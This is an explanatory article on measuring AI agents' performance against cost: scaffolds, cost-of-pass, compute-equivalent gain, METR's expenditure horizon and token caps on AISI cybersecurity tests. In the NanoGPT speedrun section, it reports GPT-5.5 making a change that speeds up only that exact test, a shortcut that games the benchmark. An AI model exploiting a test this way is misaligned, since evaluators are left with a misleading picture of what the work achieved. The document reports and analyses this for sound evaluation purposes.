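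In a repeat of the experiment with the June 2023 versions of the models, LATS cost $360 and warming again came within a point of LDB. But escalation beat a single GPT-4 answer by 87.6% to 86.5%, whereas with the newer versions it had trailed by 4.6 points. So a ranking of techniques measured on one model may not hold for another.

HumanEval was also an easy test, so Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection and debugging help on harder work, such as fixing bugs in real software. Their control is still useful because anyone who proposes an elaborate scaffold can check whether it beats plain retries at the same cost.

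### Newer scaffold comparisons

The 33-fold cost range in the $22,000 Exgentic experiment may partly reflect differences between models, although Hugging Face presents it as a measure of how much the scaffold matters. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard Data* covers several agents on three models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3. If the range runs across them, some of it comes from their different prices and behavior. Isolating the scaffold's effect would require calculating the range for each model separately.

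According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the choice of model explained more of the variation in Exgentic's performance scores than the choice of scaffold, at least among the commercial models. The scaffold still made a difference for any given model.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, offers a much cleaner comparison. It reports runs of the same model in two harnesses on ARC Prize's own benchmark, a set of small games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories.

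| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The costs are totals for the whole set of games. Both harnesses were run on the same set, so at high effort the adapter cost 54% less both in total and per game. The curves don't cross, because even the worst adapter result has a higher score and a lower cost than the best Standard result. The cost frontier therefore consists of two adapter settings, max and high.

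The table also shows why cost should be measured rather than inferred from the reasoning setting. The Standard harness became cheaper as effort rose from medium to max, perhaps because Astra worked out the games sooner and wasted fewer moves. Plotting scores against effort would have wrongly suggested that the higher scores cost more.

ARC Prize keeps both conditions because the Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. People soon compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the two scores came from different tests.

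Speed comparisons need similar care, because a provider's hardware affects how fast an agent works. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed 56 configurations of computer-use agents on the same 50 tasks. For the 54 with token counts, it also estimated how long they would have taken if every model wrote 100 tokens per second.

### Picking the winner on the test tasks

Each technique has settings, such as the number of rounds or the number of training passes. If the tester tries many settings on the test tasks and reports only the best score, luck raises that score.

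If ten configurations each solve any given task 60% of the time, the highest score among them will be about 73% on average with one run on each of 36 tasks. Averaging 12 runs per task reduces this to about 64%. This bias from selecting the highest score also favors techniques with more settings to try, and it affects the cost frontier most, since the frontier is a maximum over everything tested.

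Wei and colleagues made 12 runs per task by default, which limits the problem, but they picked the best point for each technique from its results on the 36 test tasks. Their confidence intervals account for chance differences between runs on those tasks, but not for how much the scores would change with 36 other tasks, so small differences between the techniques deserve little weight.

The usual remedy is to choose the settings on development tasks and then run only the chosen version on the test tasks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests splitting the tasks, using one part to choose the best baseline and the other to score it. Both methods need held-out tasks, and benchmarks often lack a suitable set. According to Hugging Face, Kapoor and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 benchmarks they checked lacked one.

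### Unequal effort

Researchers usually know their own technique best and spend the most time improving it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, one multi-agent method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but a later audit by other researchers put it 2.4 points behind. The two tests also differed in other ways, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

A matched budget can leave out this effort. The 7.1 hours for self-training in Wei's study cover one fine-tuning run of five passes, but the researchers also trained a version with ten passes and tried two ways of preparing the data and kept the better one. Under PACE, testers should log the tokens used in such searches separately, so that readers can see how much work went into each curve.

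Kapoor and colleagues tried to be fair to the agents they criticized. They asked the developers of LATS for the right settings, and they ran LDB with GPT-4 as the debugger. The original LDB paper didn't include that version, which was LDB's best.

*Do More Agents Help?* instead rebuilt published designs in a common setting. This treats them equally, but a design may lose features that made the original effective. The better approach depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know why one technique beats another needs to put equal effort into both. A safety evaluator cares more about the best result anyone can get, and should tune each technique as far as possible, even if some take more work.

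### Gains that don't add up

The gains from different techniques often overlap, so they can't simply be added. Suppose a better prompt raises the success rate of a single attempt from 50% to 70%, and making three attempts with the old prompt raises it from 50% to 87.5%. Adding both gains to 50% would give an impossible 107.5%. If the attempts are independent and every task is equally hard, at least one of three attempts with the better prompt succeeds 97.3% of the time, so the better prompt adds 20 points with one attempt but only about 10 with three.

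At a fixed budget, compute spent on one technique also leaves less for the others. After self-training, Wei's budget of 8 GPU-hours had enough left for three attempts instead of 33. Longer training also makes those attempts less varied, which reduces how much they can add.

Techniques can also undermine each other more directly. Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes, but agents that talk to each other tend to converge on the same answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 exam questions for three rounds. The copies unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with 13,982. The accuracy difference is within the margin of error, but the debate used 40% more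 tokens.

Some pairs of techniques may improve performance by more than the sum of their separate gains. In long runs, Wei's agents sometimes filled the model's context, especially when the scaffold didn't shorten the history. More rounds add little without shortening, and shortening does nothing for a short run, but an agent with both could keep working. A tester can find such effects only by running the combinations. Five on-or-off techniques make 32 combinations at every budget, and Wei and colleagues tested only a few of them.

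## Expressing a technique's gain as one number

Two performance–cost curves show what a technique adds at every budget, but people who choose or report on a technique usually want a single number. METR lists ten candidates in its July 2026 review, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two curves.

Suppose a tester compares a plain scaffold (the baseline) with one that keeps better notes (the technique) on 100 faults like the shop's double charge. The scores are made up, and the cost is the average for one attempt at a task:

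| Cost per attempt | Baseline | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 20% |
| $10 | 40% | 50% |
| $100 | 60% | 80% |

### Gain at a fixed cost

The simplest summary fixes a cost $c$ and subtracts one score from the other:

$$\Delta(c) = s_T(c) - s_B(c),$$

where $s_T$ and $s_B$ are the scores with the technique and with the baseline. The gain is zero at $1, 10 points at $10 and 20 points at $100. If both curves had flattened by $10, the tester could report the gain there and leave it at that. But both are still rising at $100, so no budget is the obvious one to use, and someone who wants to promote the technique can simply pick the largest.

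Equal gains in percentage points can also differ in value. At $10, the technique cuts failures from 60 per hundred tasks to 50, and at $100 it cuts them from 40 to 20. Where reliability matters, METR suggests converting a success rate $p$ to $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, which rises by 1 each time the failure rate falls tenfold. The gain at $100 is almost four times the gain at $10 on this scale, compared with twice in percentage points.

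### Cost ratio at a fixed score

The tester can instead fix a score $s$ and compare what it costs to reach it:

$$\rho(s) = \frac{c_B(s)}{c_T(s)},$$

where $c_B(s)$ and $c_T(s)$ are the lowest costs at which the two curves reach $s$. With only three measured budgets, the tester has to interpolate, here with straight lines on a logarithmic cost axis. The baseline reaches 50% halfway between $10 and $100 on that axis, which is $10^{1.5}$, or about $31.60. The technique gets there for $10, so it is 3.2 times cheaper. At 60% the costs are $100 and $21.50, a ratio of 4.6.

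If the technique made every result cheaper by the same factor, this ratio would be the same at every score and would describe the whole improvement. In the example, it grows from 1 at a score of 20% to 4.6 at 60%. Above 60% the ratio is undefined because the baseline never scored that high, so this summary leaves out the technique's best result. The tester could extend the baseline's line to 80% at $1,000, which would give a ratio of 10, but this assumes that the baseline would keep improving, which has not been tested.

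The ratio also depends on the method of interpolation. With interpolation on a linear cost axis, the baseline would reach 50% at $55, and the ratio would be 5.5 instead of 3.2.

### Slope

The slope is the number of points that each tenfold increase in cost adds:

$$g = \frac{s(c_2)-s(c_1)}{\log_{10}c_2-\log_{10}c_1}.$$

The slope is 20 points per tenfold increase in budget for the baseline and 30 for the technique, so the gap between them widens by 10 points with each one. The slope is useful when neither curve has flattened, because the gain at one budget then gives little idea of the gain at the next. The slope at the cap, used earlier to detect plateaus, is the same quantity measured over the last doubling of the budget.

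A slope doesn't measure how high a technique scores. Another technique that scored 0%, 30% and 60% at the three budgets would also have a slope of 30 but would never beat the baseline. The slope also can't stay constant for long, because the first technique would reach 100% at about $460.

For scores without a ceiling, such as how much faster a program runs, researchers often use an elasticity, the percentage change in score for each 1% change in cost. Slope and elasticity can show different trends in the same data. The baseline's slope is constant, but its elasticity falls from 0.30 to 0.18 because its score first doubles and then rises by only 50%.

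### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and success rate into the expected price of one correct answer. If one attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $R$, the cost-of-pass is

$$v = \frac{C}{R}.$$

The formula assumes that the user keeps making independent attempts until one succeeds, which takes $1/R$ attempts on average. If $R$ is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite. For the example:

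| Cost per attempt | Baseline | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 | $25 | $20 |
| $100 | $167 | $125 |

The lowest cost-of-pass is $5 with or without the technique. Someone who can retry cheaply would make $1 attempts and gain nothing from better notes.

These figures hold only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. If the 20% score at $1 came from 20 tasks that the agent always solves and 80 that it never solves, retrying would not help with the 80. Erol and colleagues therefore define cost-of-pass for each problem separately. Suppose that at $1 per attempt, an agent always solves one problem and solves another once in 100 tries. The costs-of-pass are $1 and $100, which average $50.50, but dividing $1 by the average success rate gives about $2.

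To keep the average finite, they let a human expert take over any problem that would cost more with a model. They estimate the expert's cost at $58 for a graduate-level science question from GPQA Diamond and up to $20 for a problem from the AIME mathematics contest. On AIME, the small model Llama-3.1-8B lowered the average cost only to $15.33, because the expert still had to solve most of the problems. OpenAI's o3-mini lowered it to $2.03, although each attempt cost roughly 90 times as much as one by Llama-3.1-8B. These models are from 2024 and early 2025.

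Success rates for hard problems are difficult to estimate from the eight attempts that Erol and colleagues made. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight, and the method would then treat the problem as impossible for that model.

They also found that majority voting over three or four answers brought no savings on any of six datasets. They conclude that techniques like this rarely justify their cost, but for voting, the result follows from the formula. Taking $k$ votes costs $kC$. The vote can be right only if at least one answer is right, which has a probability of at most $kR$. The cost-of-pass with voting is therefore at least $kC/(kR) = C/R$, which is the cost-of-pass without voting. People vote because they can't tell which answer is correct, but cost-of-pass is calculated as if they could tell at no cost.

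### Why the four summaries disagree

The summaries put the technique's benefit anywhere from nothing to 20 points because they make different assumptions about how much a user will spend and what happens after a failure. One remedy in METR's review is to state the tradeoff between score and cost explicitly. If a solved task is worth $V$ dollars and the agent gets one attempt, the user should choose the budget that gives the highest value of

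$$V s(c) - c.$$

With the three budgets in the example, the best choices are:

| Value of a solved task | Baseline: best net value | Technique: best net value | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $3 (spending $1) | $3 (spending $1) | $0 |
| $200 | $70 (spending $10) | $90 (spending $10) | $20 |
| $1,000 | $500 (spending $100) | $700 (spending $100) | $200 |

The technique is worthless to a user with low-value tasks and worth $200 a task to one with high-value tasks.

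Retrying changes this. If each $1 attempt had an independent 20% chance of solving any given task, ten attempts would solve 89% of the tasks for at most $10 per task, a higher score than either curve reaches at any budget. The average score doesn't show whether the chance is the same for every task, but repeating the $1 attempt a few times on each task would show this.

### Compute-equivalent gain

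Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a medical test may be very different achievements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with a technique, and without the technique it would take training compute $C'$ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

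$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Suppose better notes raise the baseline agent's score from 40% to 50% at a budget of $10. If its developer would need five times the training compute to get the same improvement without them, the notes have a compute-equivalent gain of 5 at that budget.

Davidson and colleagues measured this from published results, without training any models. They looked for cases where a small model with a technique outscored a larger model without it. For example, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, trained as a verifier, picked one. The pair outscored a fine-tuned version with 175 billion parameters, which had taken an estimated 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is more than 26.

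Where they found no such pair, they sometimes fitted a trend. In one study, training the verifier on human checks of each reasoning step, instead of only final answers, added 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so they estimated the gain as $200^{8/20}$, or about 8. In general, if each tenfold increase in training compute adds $m$ points, a technique that adds $\Delta$ points has a gain of

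$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\Delta/m}.$$

Five of their estimates show how much the costs vary:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Run-time cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought (prompting a model to reason in steps) | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
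| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, the agent that searches through alternative solutions | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and many were above 20. These figures don't mark the ends of a range, because many of the estimates are lower bounds and some are far higher than 20. The one-time compute a technique needed was typically under 1% of the original training compute. That figure leaves out human labor and the extra compute that some techniques need on every task.

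This number can easily become meaningless, because a huge gain may only mean that more training barely helps on that test. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points, a 10-point improvement has a gain of 3.2, but if the increase adds only 1 point, the same improvement has a gain of 10 billion. Fitting a trend to the science-paper results gave a gain of 1,700 for fine-tuning on one mathematics benchmark, and 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. A plain language model can't attempt many agent tasks at all, so for those tasks no amount of training compute gives a sensible comparison.

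The estimates also rely on other people's experiments, whose models weren't trained for this comparison. The gain of over 9 for chain of thought comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. Adequate training would have raised its score and lowered the estimated gain from chain of thought. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they got about 1.2 to 2 on seven datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless.

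Davidson and colleagues say that they have little confidence in any single estimate but find the estimates informative when taken together. Averaging reduces errors that differ from study to study, but not errors that all point the same way. Researchers tend to publish tests on which their technique does well, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain they found on each benchmark, so the true typical gain could be well below their figures.

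A gain measured on one model also may not carry over to another. The estimate for LATS comes from GPT-3.5, which outscored a plainly prompted GPT-4 when it used LATS. But Kapoor and colleagues found that with GPT-4, LATS did no better than a single answer.

A proper experiment would train a family of models at several sizes and test each with and without the technique. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago describes a small, related experiment in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for the AI research institute Epoch AI. He and his colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error without a given improvement. But the improvements were changes to the training method, and we can't tell from a lower prediction error how much better an agent would do on a task.

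### Estimates for reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applies the same measure to a much bigger change. OpenAI's o1 was the first model trained to reason at length before it answers. To compare it with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate the training compute needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times what GPT-4o had used. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

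Some of that gain comes from using more compute at run time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because their effects multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2x from each. Even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by a further 10 to 20. A buyer who sees only the tenfold figure could easily miss the resulting increase in cost.

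The split also depends on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain and says the gains vary with the task. On about 10% of the benchmarks it checked, reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Another way to give a score meaning is to compare it with what people achieve for the same money. METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026 for optimization problems, where the score is a continuous measure of progress. It is the budget at which a human and an agent make equal progress. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are their scores after spending $x$ dollars, the horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still keeps up:

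$$H = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}.$$

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. It counts each task as passed or failed and doesn't fix how much the agent may spend. The expenditure horizon takes partial progress into account and compares the agent and the human on the same dollar scale.

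METR tried this approach on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR's results depend as much on the estimate of human effort as on the agents.

#### The price of a 1% speedup

METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six records had taken about 140 hours in total and sped up training by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1% speedup. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion. Those estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records with known times, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

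The correction factor is based on only six records, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone gives a price range of about $1,600 to $3,900. The contributors' hours also leave out general thinking and discussion. According to METR's appendix, one contributor estimated this at about 500 hours over the year, although the main text describes it as several days. Over his 18 records, 500 hours would add 28 hours per record, more than doubling the average effort. METR also leaves out GPU costs, but these were only around $280 per record for the two contributors, compared with about $3,600 for labor.

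The price also depends on the stage of the project. In an earlier note, METR (2026) classified each record by whether its main idea was imported, adapted or invented. The first 18 or so records mostly borrowed known methods, and each 1% improvement cost only about $200. METR uses the later records, for which the price stayed roughly constant while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so it can draw human progress as a straight line.

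#### What the agents achieved

METR ran six models once each, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and GPU time combined. In most runs, 70–90% of the money went to experiments.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0 because their apparent gains were only noise. The other four models had horizons of at least $600. Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000 and concludes that autonomous agents have so far had little effect on progress there.

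Some of the agents' speedups would not be useful to anyone else. GPT-5.5, for instance, stopped updating part of the network once accuracy was very close to the target, which saves time only on this exact test. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes he would accept, which leaves speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%.

Other features of the test held the agents back. They started from code that already included an AI-generated improvement, so some easy gains may already have been made. METR had earlier tried a much older starting point, record 12, but dropped those runs because the models seemed to know later records. METR also thinks its scaffold wasted money on experiments, but expects that a cheaper one would not change the horizons much, because the agents' curves flatten early.

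#### How the horizon changes with the human price

Because human progress is a straight line, the horizon equals the price of a 1% speedup multiplied by the agent's speedup, in percent, at the crossing point. METR recalculated it for two other prices. The speedups in brackets follow from dividing each horizon by the price:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
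| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

Opus 4.8's horizon is 120 times longer at the highest price than at the lowest, although the agent's runs are the same. From $2,500 to $10,000, almost all of the increase comes from the higher price, since the speedup at the crossing point barely changes. The $14,400 figure is higher than the $10,000 that METR allowed for a run, so it presumably depends on the assumption that the agent's best solution would have stayed the same after the run ended.

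METR expects comparisons between models to be more reliable than the dollar amounts and says the ranking is roughly preserved. But the order of the two models reverses at $1,000, and with only one run for each, a repeat could reverse it at the other prices too. The difference between these two models and the two at zero is much more convincing.

#### Horizon and savings

An agent with a horizon of $3,300 doesn't save its user $3,300. At the horizon, the agent and the human have made the same progress for the same money, so the saving is zero. METR therefore also defines a cost saving, the largest gap between what a human would charge for the agent's progress and what the agent cost:

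$$\max_{x \ge 0}\,\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x)) - x\}.$$

Suppose an agent finds a 0.8% speedup for $500 and reaches 1.2% after $3,000. If each 1% is worth $2,500, the agent's horizon is $3,000. But the first $500 bought progress worth $2,000, a saving of $1,500, while the next $2,500 bought progress worth only $1,000. The user would do better to stop the agent after $500 and hire a person. Restarting the agent may not help, since it is likely to find the same kinds of improvement.

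Both measures assume that agents stop improving sooner than people do. If an agent outperformed people at every budget, it would have no finite horizon, and METR's review suggests comparing the costs of reaching a fixed score instead. Neither measure covers people working with an agent's help, which may be more common. The July figures are also for older models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

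### Choosing a summary

The right summary depends on what the reader has to decide:

| What the reader wants to know | Summary to use |
|---|---|
| Which technique does best on a budget that is already fixed | Gain at that cost |
| How much cheaper a result has become that the baseline could already reach | Cost ratio at that score |
| Whether a larger budget would be worth testing | Slope near the current budget |
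| The cheapest way to get a correct answer when checking and retrying are easy | Cost-of-pass, calculated for each task |
| Roughly how a technique compares with a larger training run | Compute-equivalent gain |
| Up to what budget an agent keeps pace with a person | Expenditure horizon |
| How much money an agent saves compared with hiring a person | Cost saving |

A safety evaluator considering an attacker with a particular budget needs to know the technique's gain at that cost. A low cost-of-pass matters little if the attacker gets only one attempt. A company with automatic checks, such as the online shop, should start with cost-of-pass, because cheap retries may make the technique unnecessary.

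Whichever summary testers choose, they should state the budget or score at which they calculated it. Reporting the example technique's gain as zero at $1, 10 points at $10 and 20 points at $100 takes little more space than giving a single number and is much harder to misread.

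## How the test budget changes measured progress between models

Evaluators usually track progress by giving each new model the same test on the same budget, which can hide most of an improvement. Suppose an older model can do software jobs that take a person up to one hour, and a model released a year later can do jobs of up to eight hours. Both need 2 million tokens for each hour of human work. With a cap of 16 million tokens, the tester sees an eightfold improvement, or a doubling every four months. With a cap of 2.5 million, the older model still reaches one hour, but the newer one runs out of tokens on jobs longer than an hour and a quarter. The tester would calculate a doubling time of just over three years.

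### Why the longest tasks run out first

Real agents come fairly close to this pattern. In AISI's power law for the cheapest successful runs on software and cybersecurity tasks, the number of tokens $T$ rises with the human time $h$ roughly as

$$T = a\,h^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

A budget $B$ therefore covers tasks up to $(B/a)^{1/\beta}$ long. If tokens were the only limit, 20 times the budget would let an agent finish tasks 20 times as long when $\beta = 1$, and about 72 times as long when $\beta = 0.7$.

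The software runs come from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cybersecurity runs from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Because even the runs that used the fewest tokens follow the trend, AISI thinks the trend mostly reflects the work a task requires and not just wasted tokens. But individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. AISI has checked only these two domains, and it expects that the trend may shift as models become more efficient.

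The fit also leaves out every task that no agent solved. If some long tasks need more tokens than any tester allowed, they are missing from the data, and the true exponent could be higher.

Some long tasks, however, need few tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six cybersecurity tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap. Its failures on the sixth were due to the cap alone, since it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

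### Time horizons at two budgets

The time horizon puts these results on a scale of human hours. AISI timed experts on over a third of its short cybersecurity tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate. In its usual form, this curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u - v\ln h)}},$$

where $u$ sets the overall level and $v$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 0.8.

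To get horizons at several budgets, AISI fits the curve to "token-censored" success rates. A run that solves its task after 6 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 2.5 million and as a success at 50 million. The results were:

| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

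Both horizons grew six- or sevenfold when the budget grew twentyfold. The power law would give a 20- to 72-fold increase, so the token budget can't have been the only limit. The models presumably also lacked the ability to do many of the tasks.

The 14-hour figure needs particular caution because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the data contain no point at which success drops off, and an ordinary fit can push the horizon toward infinity. AISI adds a penalty that discourages extreme fits, which makes the estimate finite but also affects its value. In its earlier post, AISI said that horizons become impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million-token cap. It is safer to conclude only that the frontier horizon at 50 million tokens is much longer than two hours.

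The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, although AISI's two results cover different periods. The steeper trend also depends on the same uncertain long horizons.

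AISI deliberately chose the low cap, which keeps the horizons measurable and lets AISI compare new models with old ones, but understates what the new ones can do. If a tester raised the cap for each generation instead, they could not tell whether gains came from better models or bigger budgets.

### Runs that the cap stopped

Counting a stopped run as a failure is correct if the aim is to measure what a model can do within the cap. Medical statistics offers a better method for estimating what the model could do with more tokens. When a patient is still alive at the end of a study, doctors record only that death comes after that date.

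Applied to agents, the method uses two unknowns. Let $p$ be the chance that a run would eventually succeed with no cap, and let $G(c)$ be the share of those eventual successes that arrive by budget $c$. The probability of seeing no success by the cap is then

$$1 - p\,G(c).$$

If the tester had capped the five runs on the shop's double-charging fault at 2 million tokens, two would have passed, which suggests that $p\,G(c)$ is about 0.4. That result fits both an agent that has a 40% chance of success and always succeeds early, and an agent that has an 80% chance but finds only half its solutions by 2 million tokens. The full runs showed that the second description was right. With only the capped runs, the tester would have to assume something about the shape of $G$, or learn it from other tasks and models, to choose between the two.

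The method also assumes that the cap stopped the run for reasons unrelated to how well the agent was doing. This holds for a fixed token limit, but not for a rule that ends a run when the agent starts repeating itself, since those runs were probably less likely to succeed.

### Larger budgets on cybersecurity tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, provided the clearest early evidence that fixed caps had become too small. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models from before and during November 2025 on part of their own private task collections. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction.

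Newer models gained more from the larger budgets. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rates AISI measured by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. They could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds, and they had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

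Individual runs were fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, a version of cost-of-pass calculated over a whole set of runs. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI proposes using the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending.

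That point is useful for estimating how many tokens a success takes, but it can be a poor guide to what an agent is capable of. With a cap of 0.4 million tokens, the five shop runs use 2 million in total and produce one success. With a cap of 10 million, each success takes 5.65 million. The 0.4 million cap uses the fewest tokens per success, but the agent appears to solve the fault only 20% of the time at that cap.

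AISI also tests agents on longer attacks, using two cyber ranges. Each range simulates a small company network without active defenders, and the agent starts with a foothold inside it. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of test in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI counts how many the agent completes. Three of the five models McFadyen and colleagues examined on this range were still improving at 100 million tokens.

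A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The difference could easily be chance. More strikingly, the new Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had already tested an earlier version under the same name, so a model can change noticeably between tests without being renamed.

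### Running until the curve is flat

One alternative to a fixed cap is to let every model run until its score stops improving. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this for METR's original time horizons, setting token limits high enough for success rates to plateau. METR (2026) points out that this approach roughly measures the score at the highest reasonable level of spending, and that the measure is not well defined if the score never plateaus.

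That problem has now appeared on Terminal-Bench and AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, where every model was still improving at the budget cap. METR's method suits SWE-Bench Pro better, because the largest usual budget already captured nearly all the gains there. AISI and Irregular acknowledge that METR's results suggest their own finding may not hold for all software tasks.

A test budget that was high enough for one generation of models can be too low for the next. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr gives the example of PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers. People scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. joelbkr thinks the difference in time was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the best models' scores leveled off after a few hours.

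Longer tasks will make plateaus harder to reach. In November 2026, METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite. If AISI's power law holds for these tasks, they will also need far more tokens.

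### Do longer horizons cost more per hour?

Running models to a plateau measures what they can do at almost any price, which raises the question of whether that price is growing. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed checking the hourly cost of an agent's work. If a task takes a person $h$ hours and costs the agent $C$ dollars, the rate is

$$r = \frac{C}{h}.$$

Ord estimated these rates from a METR chart of time horizon against cost. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240, nearly 25 times as much as a 45-minute task (about $10), though it was less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

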